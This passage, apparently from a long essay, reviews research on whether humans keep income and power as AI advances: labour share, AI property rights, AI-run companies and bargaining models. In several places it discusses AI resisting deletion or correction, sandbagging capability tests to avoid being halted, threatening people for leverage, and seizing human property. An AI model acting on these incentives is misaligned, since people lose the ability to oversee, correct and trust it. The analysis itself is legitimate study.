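In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept much of his reasoning but doubt several of his assumptions. They point out that some work may be valuable because a human does it. A machine that ran faster than any sprinter wouldn't replace the sprinter, since spectators come to see human effort and achievement. Restrepo anticipates this point and thinks enough compute could usually make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether parents would refuse far better medical care for a sick child because a machine provided it. He is probably right about medicine, but the example doesn't show that spectators would accept machines in place of athletes.

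The exception could matter a great deal. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that as people get richer, their spending shifts towards things like healthcare, entertainment and education. If people kept spending half their income on services that they would accept only from a human, the share of income paid as wages need not fall to zero. Economists have seen something similar with manufacturing, which became so productive that goods got cheap and people spent more of their budgets on services.

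Demand for work that people prefer humans to do is the best reason to doubt that human work will become economically trivial, but it's a weaker reason to think that humans will stay in charge. AI systems would have little use for a human priest or footballer, so the customers would mostly be other humans. Their spending could keep everyone employed, but it couldn't exceed what humans received from the rest of the economy. If that income shrank relative to total output, so would the wages of priests and footballers.

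Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would benefit. Restrepo compares an economy with advanced AI to one with no automation. Today's economy is already partly automated, so his result doesn't guarantee that anyone will be better off than they are now. Thompson and colleagues cite research finding that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. They also worry that the owners of AI companies could become powerful enough to stop markets from paying workers what their work is worth.

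Their remaining doubts are about the supply of inputs. Growth could stall for lack of rare earth minerals, since neither human nor machine labour can create more of them. Growth in compute may also slow. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in the decade to 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, though specialised chips have kept improving for longer. If chips stop getting better, doubling the world's compute would mean roughly doubling spending on it.

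That could delay Restrepo's end state for a long time, but better software might make up for much of the slowdown. Thompson and colleagues report that improvements in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, or more than 14 doublings in nine years. This figure measures the compute needed to train one kind of model, not to do a job, so it can't be used directly in Restrepo's formula. But it suggests that counting only chips would underestimate how quickly the labour share could fall.

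### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply to fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. People can benefit from trading with someone who is better than they are at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI system gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. If the person cooks a meal and trades it for three reports, the person gets three reports for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI system's owner gets a meal for three reports instead of five.

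The argument is sound. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use it to argue that humans could have something to sell for much longer than many expect. People may remain better than machines at some valuable activities. Even when machines are better at all of them, machine time may be too valuable for owners to spend on everything.

Restrepo's model is consistent with this, but it also allows full employment with a labour share close to zero. Suppose AI systems become so numerous that some of them cook too. The price of a meal then settles at five reports, the number an AI system could write in the time it takes to make a meal. The person still has a job, and it pays better than before. But five reports are only a twentieth of what one AI system produces in an hour, and adding more systems doesn't raise that wage. With a million systems, the person earns one twenty-millionth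 of what the systems produce.

A job may not pay enough to live on. Workers need food, warmth and housing, which take land and energy. Suppose the land and energy that sustain a person for an hour could instead run an AI system for six minutes, long enough for it to write ten reports. If chips were cheap, the owners of the land and energy could charge nearly the price of ten reports for them. A cook who earns the price of five reports an hour couldn't pay that. The cook would have a comparative advantage and a willing employer but couldn't live on the wage. Ricardo's principle implies that both sides gain from a trade compared with not trading, but the worker's gain may not be enough to live on.

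Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compared human workers to horses in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. He said there might be plenty of work for everyone if there were only a few machines. But when people can make more machines than they need, the machines could be better at most jobs, as cars are now better than horses at most transport. Horses can still pull carts, but the work rarely earns enough to feed them.

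Restrepo concedes that scarce land and energy weaken his proof that workers gain, because the zone without AI in his proof would have to bid against everyone else for them. He expects AI to increase the supply of both. He adds that if they stayed scarce, their owners would earn more, and that people own land just as they own their labour. This is less reassuring for tenants with nothing to sell except their work, who could face a fixed wage and a rising rent.

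### How far wages are from the end state

The overall division of income so far shows no sign of the collapse. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, puts the labour share at roughly 60%, about the same as Kulveit and colleagues' figure for the United States. The conversation also puts the share near that level for many hundreds of years. That can only be a loose claim, since official national accounts date from the twentieth century, but even a rough 60% is vastly higher than 0.1%.

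Restrepo's formula applies only after machines can do all bottleneck work, so labor's current 60% share of income can't be used in it to work out how much compute the world has. Wages today still reflect the scarcity of people who can do things that machines can't. His figures on raw computing capacity give a rough idea of how far there is to go. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and that of a human brain at between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. On these figures, eight billion brains would have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all the world's computers.

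Compute would have to double 13 to 23 times to catch up, and ten more times to bring the labour share down to 0.1%. By Restrepo's figures, computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023, or about ten doublings in 16 years. At that pace, it would take 20 to 40 years to catch up and about 16 more for the labour share to fall to 0.1%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because machines might need far less or far more compute than a brain to do a job, and recent investment in AI suggests that compute is now growing faster than it did from 2007 to 2023.

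Automation also still costs too much to replace many workers. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, such as checking products by eye. It found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The analysis covers only computer vision and predates today's AI agents, which can do many kinds of office work with the same software. A law firm can buy a subscription to such software, so its costs are very different from those of a bakery that needs its own cameras and its own trained model.

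A steady labour share isn't strong evidence that the end state is far away. Gains and losses in different occupations can cancel out in the total, and in Restrepo's model the last people who can do an essential task are highly paid. Employment figures aren't strong evidence either, because people in his end state can still have jobs. A clearer sign that it was near would be wages falling behind output across most occupations while the owners of compute received most of the growth.

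### Living on capital and legal rights

If people can't live on wages, they might live on what they own. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the returns. Hanson's earlier answer, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), relies on property. He compares a future with very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need cheap goods and neighbours who respect their property, even if those neighbours don't value their skills or share their opinions. Hanson thinks that if the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, humans' "retirement income" should buy a "comfortable if not central place" in the new world.

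His book *The Age of Em* develops a version of this in which the machines are emulations, software copies of human brains. In the interview, Hanson describes an economy in which emulations earn barely enough to exist, while all humans have to retire but are collectively rich and quickly become richer. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan restates Hanson's idea as one in which emulations live on their wages and humans live well on the land, capital and robots they own.

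Caplan doubts that this would last. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argues that emulations with human-like psychology would develop a separate identity and come into conflict with rich humans who contribute nothing. At Hanson's typical emulation speed, a thousand times human speed, a thousand emulated generations would pass within one 30-year human generation. If each brought a 0.1% risk of a catastrophic conflict, the total risk would be about 63%. But Hanson expects the whole era to last perhaps a year or two of ordinary time, which lowers the risk to between 3% and 7% on the same assumptions. He says he doesn't know what comes next, so his scenario isn't much of a guide to whether human property would survive for long.

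Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, try to give AI systems a reason to respect human property. AI systems are themselves property today, so a company can delete one whose goals only partly match its own and train a replacement. A system that can plan therefore has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A treaty wouldn't help, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue to enforce it.

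Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue over harm done to them, as corporations can. People could then offer an AI system compute for its own projects in exchange for, say, a cancer treatment. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and Salib and Goldstein argue that both sides would expect to gain more from a long series of deals than from fighting. They don't think a right against being switched off would reduce the incentive to fight in the same way, because it would benefit AI systems only by making humans worse off, and humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it.

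Matthew Barnett makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He imagines an AI system of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it steals, people may deactivate it and end its paperclip production, but if the law lets it earn money, it can buy paperclips instead. A critic in the discussion replies that the system might get more by committing crimes it expected to get away with. AI systems as a group could also gain by agreeing to take everything humans own. Barnett answers that antisocial strategies usually fail in societies that punish them. That is a good answer while humans and law-abiding AI systems can do the punishing, but a poor one if the AI systems needed to enforce the law would gain from breaking it.

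*The case for AI property rights* argues that even then, AI systems that rely on property law would hesitate to expropriate humans, because their own property might be taken next. But a powerful group can often take one class's property while protecting its own. Governments have carried out land reforms without abolishing ownership, and settlers took land from Indigenous peoples and then kept careful title deeds. The difference between humans and AI systems would be at least as easy to recognise as the differences between those groups.

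In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Dwarkesh Patel compares humans in an AI economy to pensioners. He says well-paid Americans give up roughly a fifth of their income to support old people they have never met, mainly because leaving the system would be worse. The comparison is encouraging, but pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old, whereas AI systems don't expect to become human.

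All these proposals also depend on trade with humans remaining valuable. After ten doublings in Restrepo's model, human work adds only 0.1% to output, so AI systems would trade with humans mainly to get what humans own, which they could also seize. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest in the early years, when people still do essential work. A peace established then would have to last after that work was no longer essential.

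### Why owners might lose control

Beren Millidge doubts that owning everything at the start would keep humans in charge, even in an entirely peaceful transition. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he gives the example of Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled the political system before the Industrial Revolution. This should have put it in an ideal position to own the factories, but within 100 to 200 years it was at best a minor player.

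Millidge argues that landowners understood farming but were poor judges of the most profitable assets, which were new ones such as railways and steel mills. They also couldn't buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that started small and financed themselves from profits. Modern investors have the same problem, since a fund that tracks the largest listed companies owns no part of a start-up that doesn't need outside money. This weakens Patel's proposal to secure people's future through shares in such a fund.

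Owners also lack the information to capture all the value their capital creates. A medieval landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge almost the whole surplus as rent. The landlord of a factory site did not know how much the factory would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gains. Millidge expects AI systems that trade on their own account to accumulate capital in the same way, even if humans own everything at first.

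Millidge calls it essentially impossible for the original owners to keep their share of a fast-growing economy unless they capture 100% of the value. This is true in the very long run, but how fast their share shrinks depends on how much of the value they fail to capture. If owners lose 1% of their share each time the economy renews its capital, it takes 69 rounds for their share to fall by half. If they lose 50% each time, less than 1% of their original share is left after seven rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents have historically captured less than half the value, which puts his prediction nearer the faster case.

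Readers of Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagreed online about what happened to Europe's nobility. One pointed out that the nobles' heirs are still very rich on average. Others replied that these heirs are the survivors of a much larger class, many of whose members lost everything to revolution or land reform. Both sides could be right, since a duke's descendants may live very well without having any more say over the country than other rich people. Millidge expects the disempowerment to be relative, with most people living better than they do now.

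The aristocracy lost ground to people who could own what they earned. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* notes that AI systems can't do this under present law. As long as that remains true and people can enforce it, any value one human owner loses goes to another. Millidge accepts this and concludes that humanity must prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

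His advice conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's. Property rights might make AI systems less likely to seize power, but they would also let AI systems accumulate wealth, and humans could fall behind even if nobody cheated. Suppose humans begin with 99% of all capital, everyone earns 20% a year, and AI systems reinvest everything while humans spend half of their returns. After about 53 years, AI systems would own half of all capital. A society that granted these rights would be accepting a slow loss of dominance to reduce the risk of a violent one. That could be sensible, but supporters of these rights should acknowledge the trade-off.

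### Delegated investment and companies run by AI

Barring AI systems from owning property wouldn't solve the whole problem, because owners rarely run what they own. Millidge observes that managers know and care far more about a company than its investors do, since an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. He expects the gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that are cleverer and faster than the shareholders. Humans could permanently lose control while still legally owning nearly everything.

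People may delegate the investing too. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* discusses a prediction that everyone will have about equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return, which would keep each person's share of human wealth fixed. Investors who ignored the advice would lose money, so most people would follow it. They would still be in control if they broadly understood how their money was being used and could move it when they objected. But if every adviser recommended much the same thing for reasons no client could follow, being able to change advisers would give clients little control.

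One reply in the discussion of Millidge's essay argues that ownership could protect humans if people learned to align AI systems without making them less productive. Owners would then have managers and advisers who were as clever as any rival's and entirely devoted to their interests. It would be like an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had their own industrialists and workers, who wanted only to enrich them. Humans could keep most of the capital, even in competition with AI systems that weren't aligned. This is persuasive, but it means that owning property would protect humans only to the extent that their AI systems were aligned.

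In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a formal structure for companies managed by AI. Humans would own this algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The human owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and an action would count as the company's only if taken with that certificate. The manager could pass limited permissions to other AI systems.

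A-corps are mainly meant to provide accountability. AI systems can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so after an accident a court might be unable to tell which system was responsible. An A-corp would connect every action to an identifiable human owner. It would also have assets to lose, which would give the AI systems running it a reason to obey the law. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps with careless internal controls to waste their compute and money and disappear, while those whose AI systems pursue consistent goals survive.

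They write that those goals will generally match the goals of the senior AI managers. This would make the companies easier for courts to deal with, but it would also separate ownership from control, which worries Millidge. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons, so today's law still puts a human between owners and AI managers, at least formally. An A-corp's owners would keep final control only if they could transfer the certificate from one manager to another without ruining the business. They would also need to know when to do so, and most of their information about the company would come from the manager.

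## How much bargaining power humans would keep

Peaceful trade with AI systems can protect humans only while humans have something to bargain with. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued that people keep bargaining power, at work and in politics, as long as they remain indispensable to production. Mohseni (2026) tests hopes like this with a simple mathematical model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In biology, mutualism is a relationship in which both partners do better than they would without each other. Humans have leverage when they can get better terms by withholding something from AI systems or imposing losses on them. Mohseni argues that humans lose this leverage as AI becomes more capable, and that mutualism then lasts only if AI is sufficiently aligned with them.

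### What a bargain guarantees

In the model, humans and AI systems divide one unit of resources, and each group acts as a single party. A group's preferences are just a summary of what it reliably does, so the model doesn't assume that AI has feelings.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | Humans' share of all resources, from 0 to 1 |
| *s* | How productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI, more with it) |
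| κ | AI capability: how much AI achieves of its own goal per unit of resources |
| θ | AI independence: the fraction of its productivity that AI keeps without human help |
| *x̄* | The smallest share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going |
| α | Alignment: the weight AI gives to human welfare, from 0 (indifference) to 1 (it cares about nothing else) |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails |
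| γ | What AI loses through conflict if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| *p* | AI's other bargaining advantages, such as patience and speed, from 0 to 1 |

Human welfare is 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *x* is the share of resources humans hold and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands. Welfare rises with *x* but levels off, since each addition helps less when people already have plenty. Before AI, humans had all the resources (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive (*s* = 5), humans can reach the same welfare with a fifth of the resources (*x* = 0.2).

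AI systems would then hold the other 80% of resources, so humans could match the baseline and still lose their dominance.

Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what that side would get if the two failed to agree. This can be worse than the baseline. For example, a shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection would rather pay than lose the shop to a fire, and the gang would rather have the money than burn the shop down. Both sides gain from the deal compared with no deal, but the shopkeeper is still worse off than if the gang had never turned up.

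Humans' disagreement point in the model, meaning what they get if bargaining breaks down, is (1 − δ) times the baseline. They could fall below the baseline without a war, for example if AI systems outbid them for land and energy. With δ = 0.5, humans would prefer any share above about 0.08 to a breakdown, but they would need a share of 0.2 to be as well off as before.

To find the share they actually get, Mohseni adapts a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash. The agreement maximises

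(human welfare − human disagreement point)<sup>1−*p*</sup> × (AI payoff − AI disagreement point)<sup>*p*</sup>.

As *p* approaches 1, humans get the least they would accept or the least that keeps them productive, whichever is greater. With δ = 0.5 and *x̄* = 0.05, they end up with half their pre-AI welfare, even if AI can produce nothing without them. Similarly, miners haven't always lived comfortably, even though mine owners can't produce coal without them.

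In a discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a critic observed that an AI could offer to refrain from releasing a pandemic in return for money, and that both sides would prefer this deal to the pandemic. Matthew Barnett replied that AI would create so much wealth that he didn't think even extortion would leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed. But in the example above, humans still fall below the baseline even though resources are five times as productive as before. Greater wealth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy people, but it doesn't give an indifferent AI any reason to satisfy them.

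### The limits of trade and threats

An indifferent AI (α = 0) gives humans resources only to get their help. If it leaves them a share *x* and they cooperate, it produces κ(1 − *x*). If it keeps everything and works alone, it produces κθ. Cooperation therefore benefits it only if

*x* < 1 − θ.

Humans need more than 20% of resources to do better than their baseline. If they can stay productive with 20% or less, trade can protect them only while θ, how well an AI could do without people as a fraction of how well it does with them, is below 0.8. An AI that could do 90% as well without people would give up at most 10% of resources for their help, which is half of the 20% that humans need to exceed.

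An AI's capability, κ, doesn't affect this condition because it multiplies both sides. A system could be a thousand times better than people at science and still have reason to trade for their help if it couldn't repair its own power lines. Humans can also manage with a smaller share of resources if those resources become more productive. With *s* = 50, they would need a share of only 0.02, and trade could protect them until θ reached 0.98, provided they could stay productive on that share. At θ = 1, however, an indifferent AI would lose by leaving them anything.

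Trade can fail well before this limit if AI is a strong bargainer. Mohseni considers a hypothetical case in which *s* is 3 and AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. A mutually beneficial deal is possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but humans fall below their baseline at about 0.34. He also solved the model for more than 16,000 combinations of parameters. Without alignment, a deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of the combinations, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and aren't probabilities.

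Competition among AI systems would benefit people by driving the price of human help up to 1 − θ, the most that help is worth to any of the systems. But as θ approaches 1, this price falls to zero, however many systems are bidding.

Humans' other source of leverage is the damage they could do. If they can do damage γ to AI when bargaining fails, the most it will concede rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. A fully independent AI might then leave humans the 0.2 they need, but only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its potential output. If the damage they can do stays fixed while AI grows, this threat soon weakens. Damage equal to 40% of AI's potential output when κ is 10 is only 4% of it when κ is 100.

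A relationship that rested only on human threats, such as cutting off AI's electricity, wouldn't be mutualism, because AI would do better without humans. The threats would also have to be credible, and people who relied on AI for food and medicine might not be willing to carry them out.

### Horses and mitochondria

Some extremely unequal partnerships have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have lived inside larger cells for more than a billion years. Mohseni thinks such relationships persist either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. Both explanations apply to mitochondria, since cells still need the energy and most mitochondrial genes have moved to the host cell's nucleus, which puts the host in control.

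A weaker partner may disappear once the stronger one no longer needs it. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a chemical pathway that made it unnecessary. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

These cases show that a partnership can survive a big difference in power, and that being useful can protect the weaker side for a very long time, though the protection can end when the usefulness does. They don't show whether or when humans will become dispensable. Horses are a particularly loose comparison, because they owned nothing, couldn't organise and had no say in whether people built tractors. People keep many of today's horses because they enjoy it, which in Mohseni's terms is care rather than exchange. Humans in that position might live well, but their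 owners would decide how many of them there were.

### How much alignment would be needed

Once AI is fully independent and humans can't impose serious costs on it, only its care for them can keep them above the baseline. Suppose AI also has all the bargaining power. Each extra unit of resources it leaves to humans costs it κ of its own goal, which it weights by 1 − α. In return it gets an increase in human welfare, which it weights by α. At the share humans need, welfare rises by *s*/*e* per unit of resources, or about 1.84 when *s* is 5. AI will therefore take humans past their baseline only if α is above

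α* = κ / (κ + 1.84).

This is about 0.84 when κ is 10, 0.98 when κ is 100 and 0.998 when κ is 1,000. AI with less bargaining power might need less alignment, but Mohseni also derives a minimum that holds however the two sides bargain. That minimum is 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100.

These numbers couldn't be measured in a laboratory. The value of α depends on the units used for human welfare and AI's goal, so 0.84 doesn't mean "84% aligned" in any ordinary sense. The trend towards 1 doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI grows more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to AI compared with what it is worth to humans at their baseline.

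The premise could easily be false. If resources become more productive for humans as fast as AI becomes more capable (*s* = κ), the required alignment α stays near 0.73 forever. When Mohseni reran his thousands of combinations with AI goals that didn't become more valuable as capability grew, none required an α of 0.9 or more. He defends the premise by arguing that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only so far, while an open-ended goal can use any resources it gets.

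Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for something close to the premise in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. He writes that if a company built an AI that wandered off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and training for this rewards persistence. He compares such systems to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without human passion.

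This argument gives good reason to expect AI systems to be persistent, but weaker reason to expect them to seek ever more resources. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, contests every pawn, but only until the game ends. Yudkowsky answers that a complicated set of goals will probably include at least one that more energy would always advance slightly. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it for the systems that companies train.

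An AI that appears aligned enough might not be, because training may teach it to care about a measurable target that only partly tracks human welfare. If half of that target is real welfare, an apparent α of 0.9 is effectively 0.82, below the 0.84 required when κ is 10.

People may also want to be able to correct AI, which is much closer to dominance than having enough resources is. In an extension of the model, humans value control with weight *c* and would use full control to correct the AI with probability ρ. Suppose no amount of consumption would make up for losing all control, and the AI's goal is bounded and fully achieved. If the AI has all the bargaining power, humans then stay above their baseline only if α is at least ρ/(ρ + *c*). With *c* = 0.3, α must be at least 0.63 if full control would lead to a correction half the time, and 0.77 if it always would. AI has more reason to resist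 better oversight because it is more likely to be corrected. So an AI with modest goals might keep people comfortable without caring much about them, but it would have to care considerably more to let them overrule it.

### Whether AI would leave people alone

Matthew Barnett makes a more optimistic argument in the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom*. As humans lose influence, he says, AI systems can harm them more easily but have less reason to. Few people today see hunter-gatherers as an obstacle to their plans. Humans harm wild animals incidentally, by clearing forests and building roads, but Barnett expects AI systems to treat people better, because people can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance themselves to keep up. AI systems might also adopt norms that protect less capable agents, since each of them could one day be less capable than its successors.

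Mohseni accepts that humans would keep their baseline if AI could get everything it wanted without taking what they have. In that case δ would be zero. But an AI with insatiable goals would want what people have and could outbid them for it.

Yudkowsky disputes the popular argument that AI would have no use for the Earth because the solar system is so large. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and an AI that collected all the rest would still have to forgo that fraction to leave the Earth its sunlight. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. Offering to trade for the sunlight wouldn't help either if the AI could get what humans offered with fewer resources elsewhere.

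The reply works for an AI that doesn't care about people at all, but it is much less persuasive for one that cares a little. Yudkowsky himself calculates that 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would keep every human body running. In Mohseni's formula, *s* is very large when people need so little. If *s* were a hundred times κ, an α of only about 0.03 would be enough. Whether humans would be safe among far more powerful AIs therefore depends heavily on whether those AIs would care about them slightly or not at all.

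Barnett's comparison with hunter-gatherers is less comforting than it sounds, because farmers and states took over most of the land that hunter-gatherers once used, often because it was useful rather than because its inhabitants posed a threat. Even those who live undisturbed today can't stop a government that decides to interfere with them.

### Bargaining while power is shifting

Humans and AI might fail to reach a good bargain even if one exists, because a promise AI makes while it is weak may not bind it once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why a declining state may start a war that leaves both sides worse off.

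Suppose humans receive 40 from an economy that produces 100, and AI receives the other 60. If humans let AI develop further, the economy will produce 1,000. Humans could then receive 100 and AI 900, which would be much better for both. But by then AI will need to give humans only 20, and both sides know this. Humans will therefore halt development if they still can, keeping their 40 and leaving AI with 60.

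In Mohseni's two-period version of the model, these wasteful halts don't happen if AI can bind itself in advance or is sufficiently aligned, but moderate alignment can make them more common. In his numerical example, humans wastefully halt development in 65% of the possible later situations when alignment (α) is 0, in 86% when it is 0.8, and in none once it reaches 0.998. At 0.8, AI is already aligned enough to leave humans everything in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing development.

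Mohseni recommends that humans build ways to hold AI to future terms while they can still halt its development, because a more powerful AI would shape the terms of anything built later. These mechanisms would have to keep working even against an AI that might eventually outthink whoever enforces them. Legal rights for AI raise a similar problem, since AI systems may be the ones enforcing the law.

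To halt development at the right moment, people also need to know how capable AI is. If they can't tell which systems are aligned, and so would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system benefits from doing badly in tests. If testers detect 60% of attempts at concealment, a system benefits from hiding its abilities whenever it loses less than 40% of the value of continuing by doing so. In Mohseni's model, every highly capable system then conceals its abilities, whether or not it is aligned, so concealment isn't evidence of bad intentions.

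The result assumes that highly capable systems are not too common. If they were, people would distrust poor test results too, and the pattern would no longer hold. It also assumes that aligned systems value their own continuation. A system that was content to let people decide whether it continued would have no reason to hide its abilities. Researchers have already got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests, which shows that they can do it but not that they would choose to. Mohseni advises against letting the decision to halt depend on capability alone, because such a rule rewards concealment.

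### Who controls what AI needs

Even when AI depends on humans, most humans may have no leverage. If several groups can supply the same essential input, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A supplier can hold out for more only if it controls something AI can't get elsewhere. Many small suppliers could gain that control by acting together, as workers do in a union.

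In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls what AI needs, and κ is 100. The elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else needs an α of 0.81 to stay above theirs when θ is only 0.5. But the example assumes that the elite bargains better and would lose less in a conflict. When Mohseni gives everyone else those advantages too, they need no alignment at θ = 0.5, so the gap at that point comes from these assumptions rather than from the elite's control of what AI needs. The assumptions are reasonable, since people who are easy to replace tend to bargain badly.

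Treating AI as a single party is also questionable. Today companies own AI systems and decide what to do with what the systems produce. Mohseni says that if AI remains a tool, the second party in his model is the people who control it, and α is how much they care about everyone else. If there are instead many AI systems with goals of their own, those that care about people may leave the giving to whichever cares most, since they all benefit when any of them gives. Mohseni also argues that selection would favour AI variants that keep more for themselves unless something reliably penalised them.

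The clearest chokepoints today are in chip production. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) identifies ASML, a Dutch company that supplies the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines required for the most advanced chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA are the main commercial suppliers of the software for designing them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the chip designer NVIDIA and a few Korean and American makers of high-bandwidth memory. It also notes that governments can restrict exports of chips, equipment and design tools. These chokepoints give real leverage to a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Other people can use that leverage only by influencing one of those governments.

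The leverage could also weaken. In *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Peter Barnett argues that the production of new chips is fairly easy to monitor because so few factories make them. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on just a few. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year on the estimates he cites. If this continued, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would fit on a single chip after about ten years at the lower rate, or less than three at the higher one. Progress may well slow before then, but training could be within reach of people whom no government was watching even if it still took many chips.

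### How far AI still depends on people

AI currently needs people for nearly all physical work. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. With today's kind of hardware, robots would have to run every mine, factory and power station that AI relies on. Cotra writes that today's AI clearly lacks the necessary abilities.

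In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population, and Lee agreed. Nobody has counted, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how the number changes. Mohseni similarly recommends monitoring AI's dependence on people as well as its capability.

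Electricity is a large part of AI's dependence on humans. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), large AI sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each, and power, cooling and grid connections now limit AI's progress more than computation does. People also curate and refine much of the data, work that *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes as one of the foundations of AI production.

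How well AI could manage without people depends on how long they stop helping. If everyone stopped work tonight, some data centres might run normally for a while, but without repairs, fuel or replacement parts, all of them would eventually shut down. In Mohseni's terms, θ might be fairly high over a day and close to zero over several years. A general strike would also hurt people long before it destroyed AI, because both rely on the same power grid.

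Cotra and Lee disagree about how long AI will depend on humans. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, gives a median estimate of 50 years, and sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but these aren't very useful. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee doubts the bodies too, especially the hands, and stresses the cost of repairs, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying. He also points to pavement delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere when he reported on them six years earlier, but still haven't done so.

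They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that chip production is valuable enough for companies to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories, where demand already exceeds supply, than for the thousands of minor suppliers they rely on, because automating each supplier would bring less profit. She expects general-purpose robots to do those suppliers' work.

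Mohseni assumes that AI's independence from humans (θ) rises with its capability, but Lee's argument suggests that independence could lag far behind. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. If the work left to people is indispensable, AI could be extremely capable and still have a low θ.

That wouldn't necessarily give the workers much leverage. Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI system could in principle run a whole society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces. It would need human bodies but no particular person's skills, so anyone able to follow instructions could replace a worker who refused. Lee estimates that the system would need tens of millions of workers, and hopes people wouldn't put up with it. A refusal on that scale would be hard to overcome. But Cotra warns that if the number needed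 fell to a few thousand, AI systems might get by with people they had coerced or who were willing to help.

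## Governments and culture that no longer depend on people

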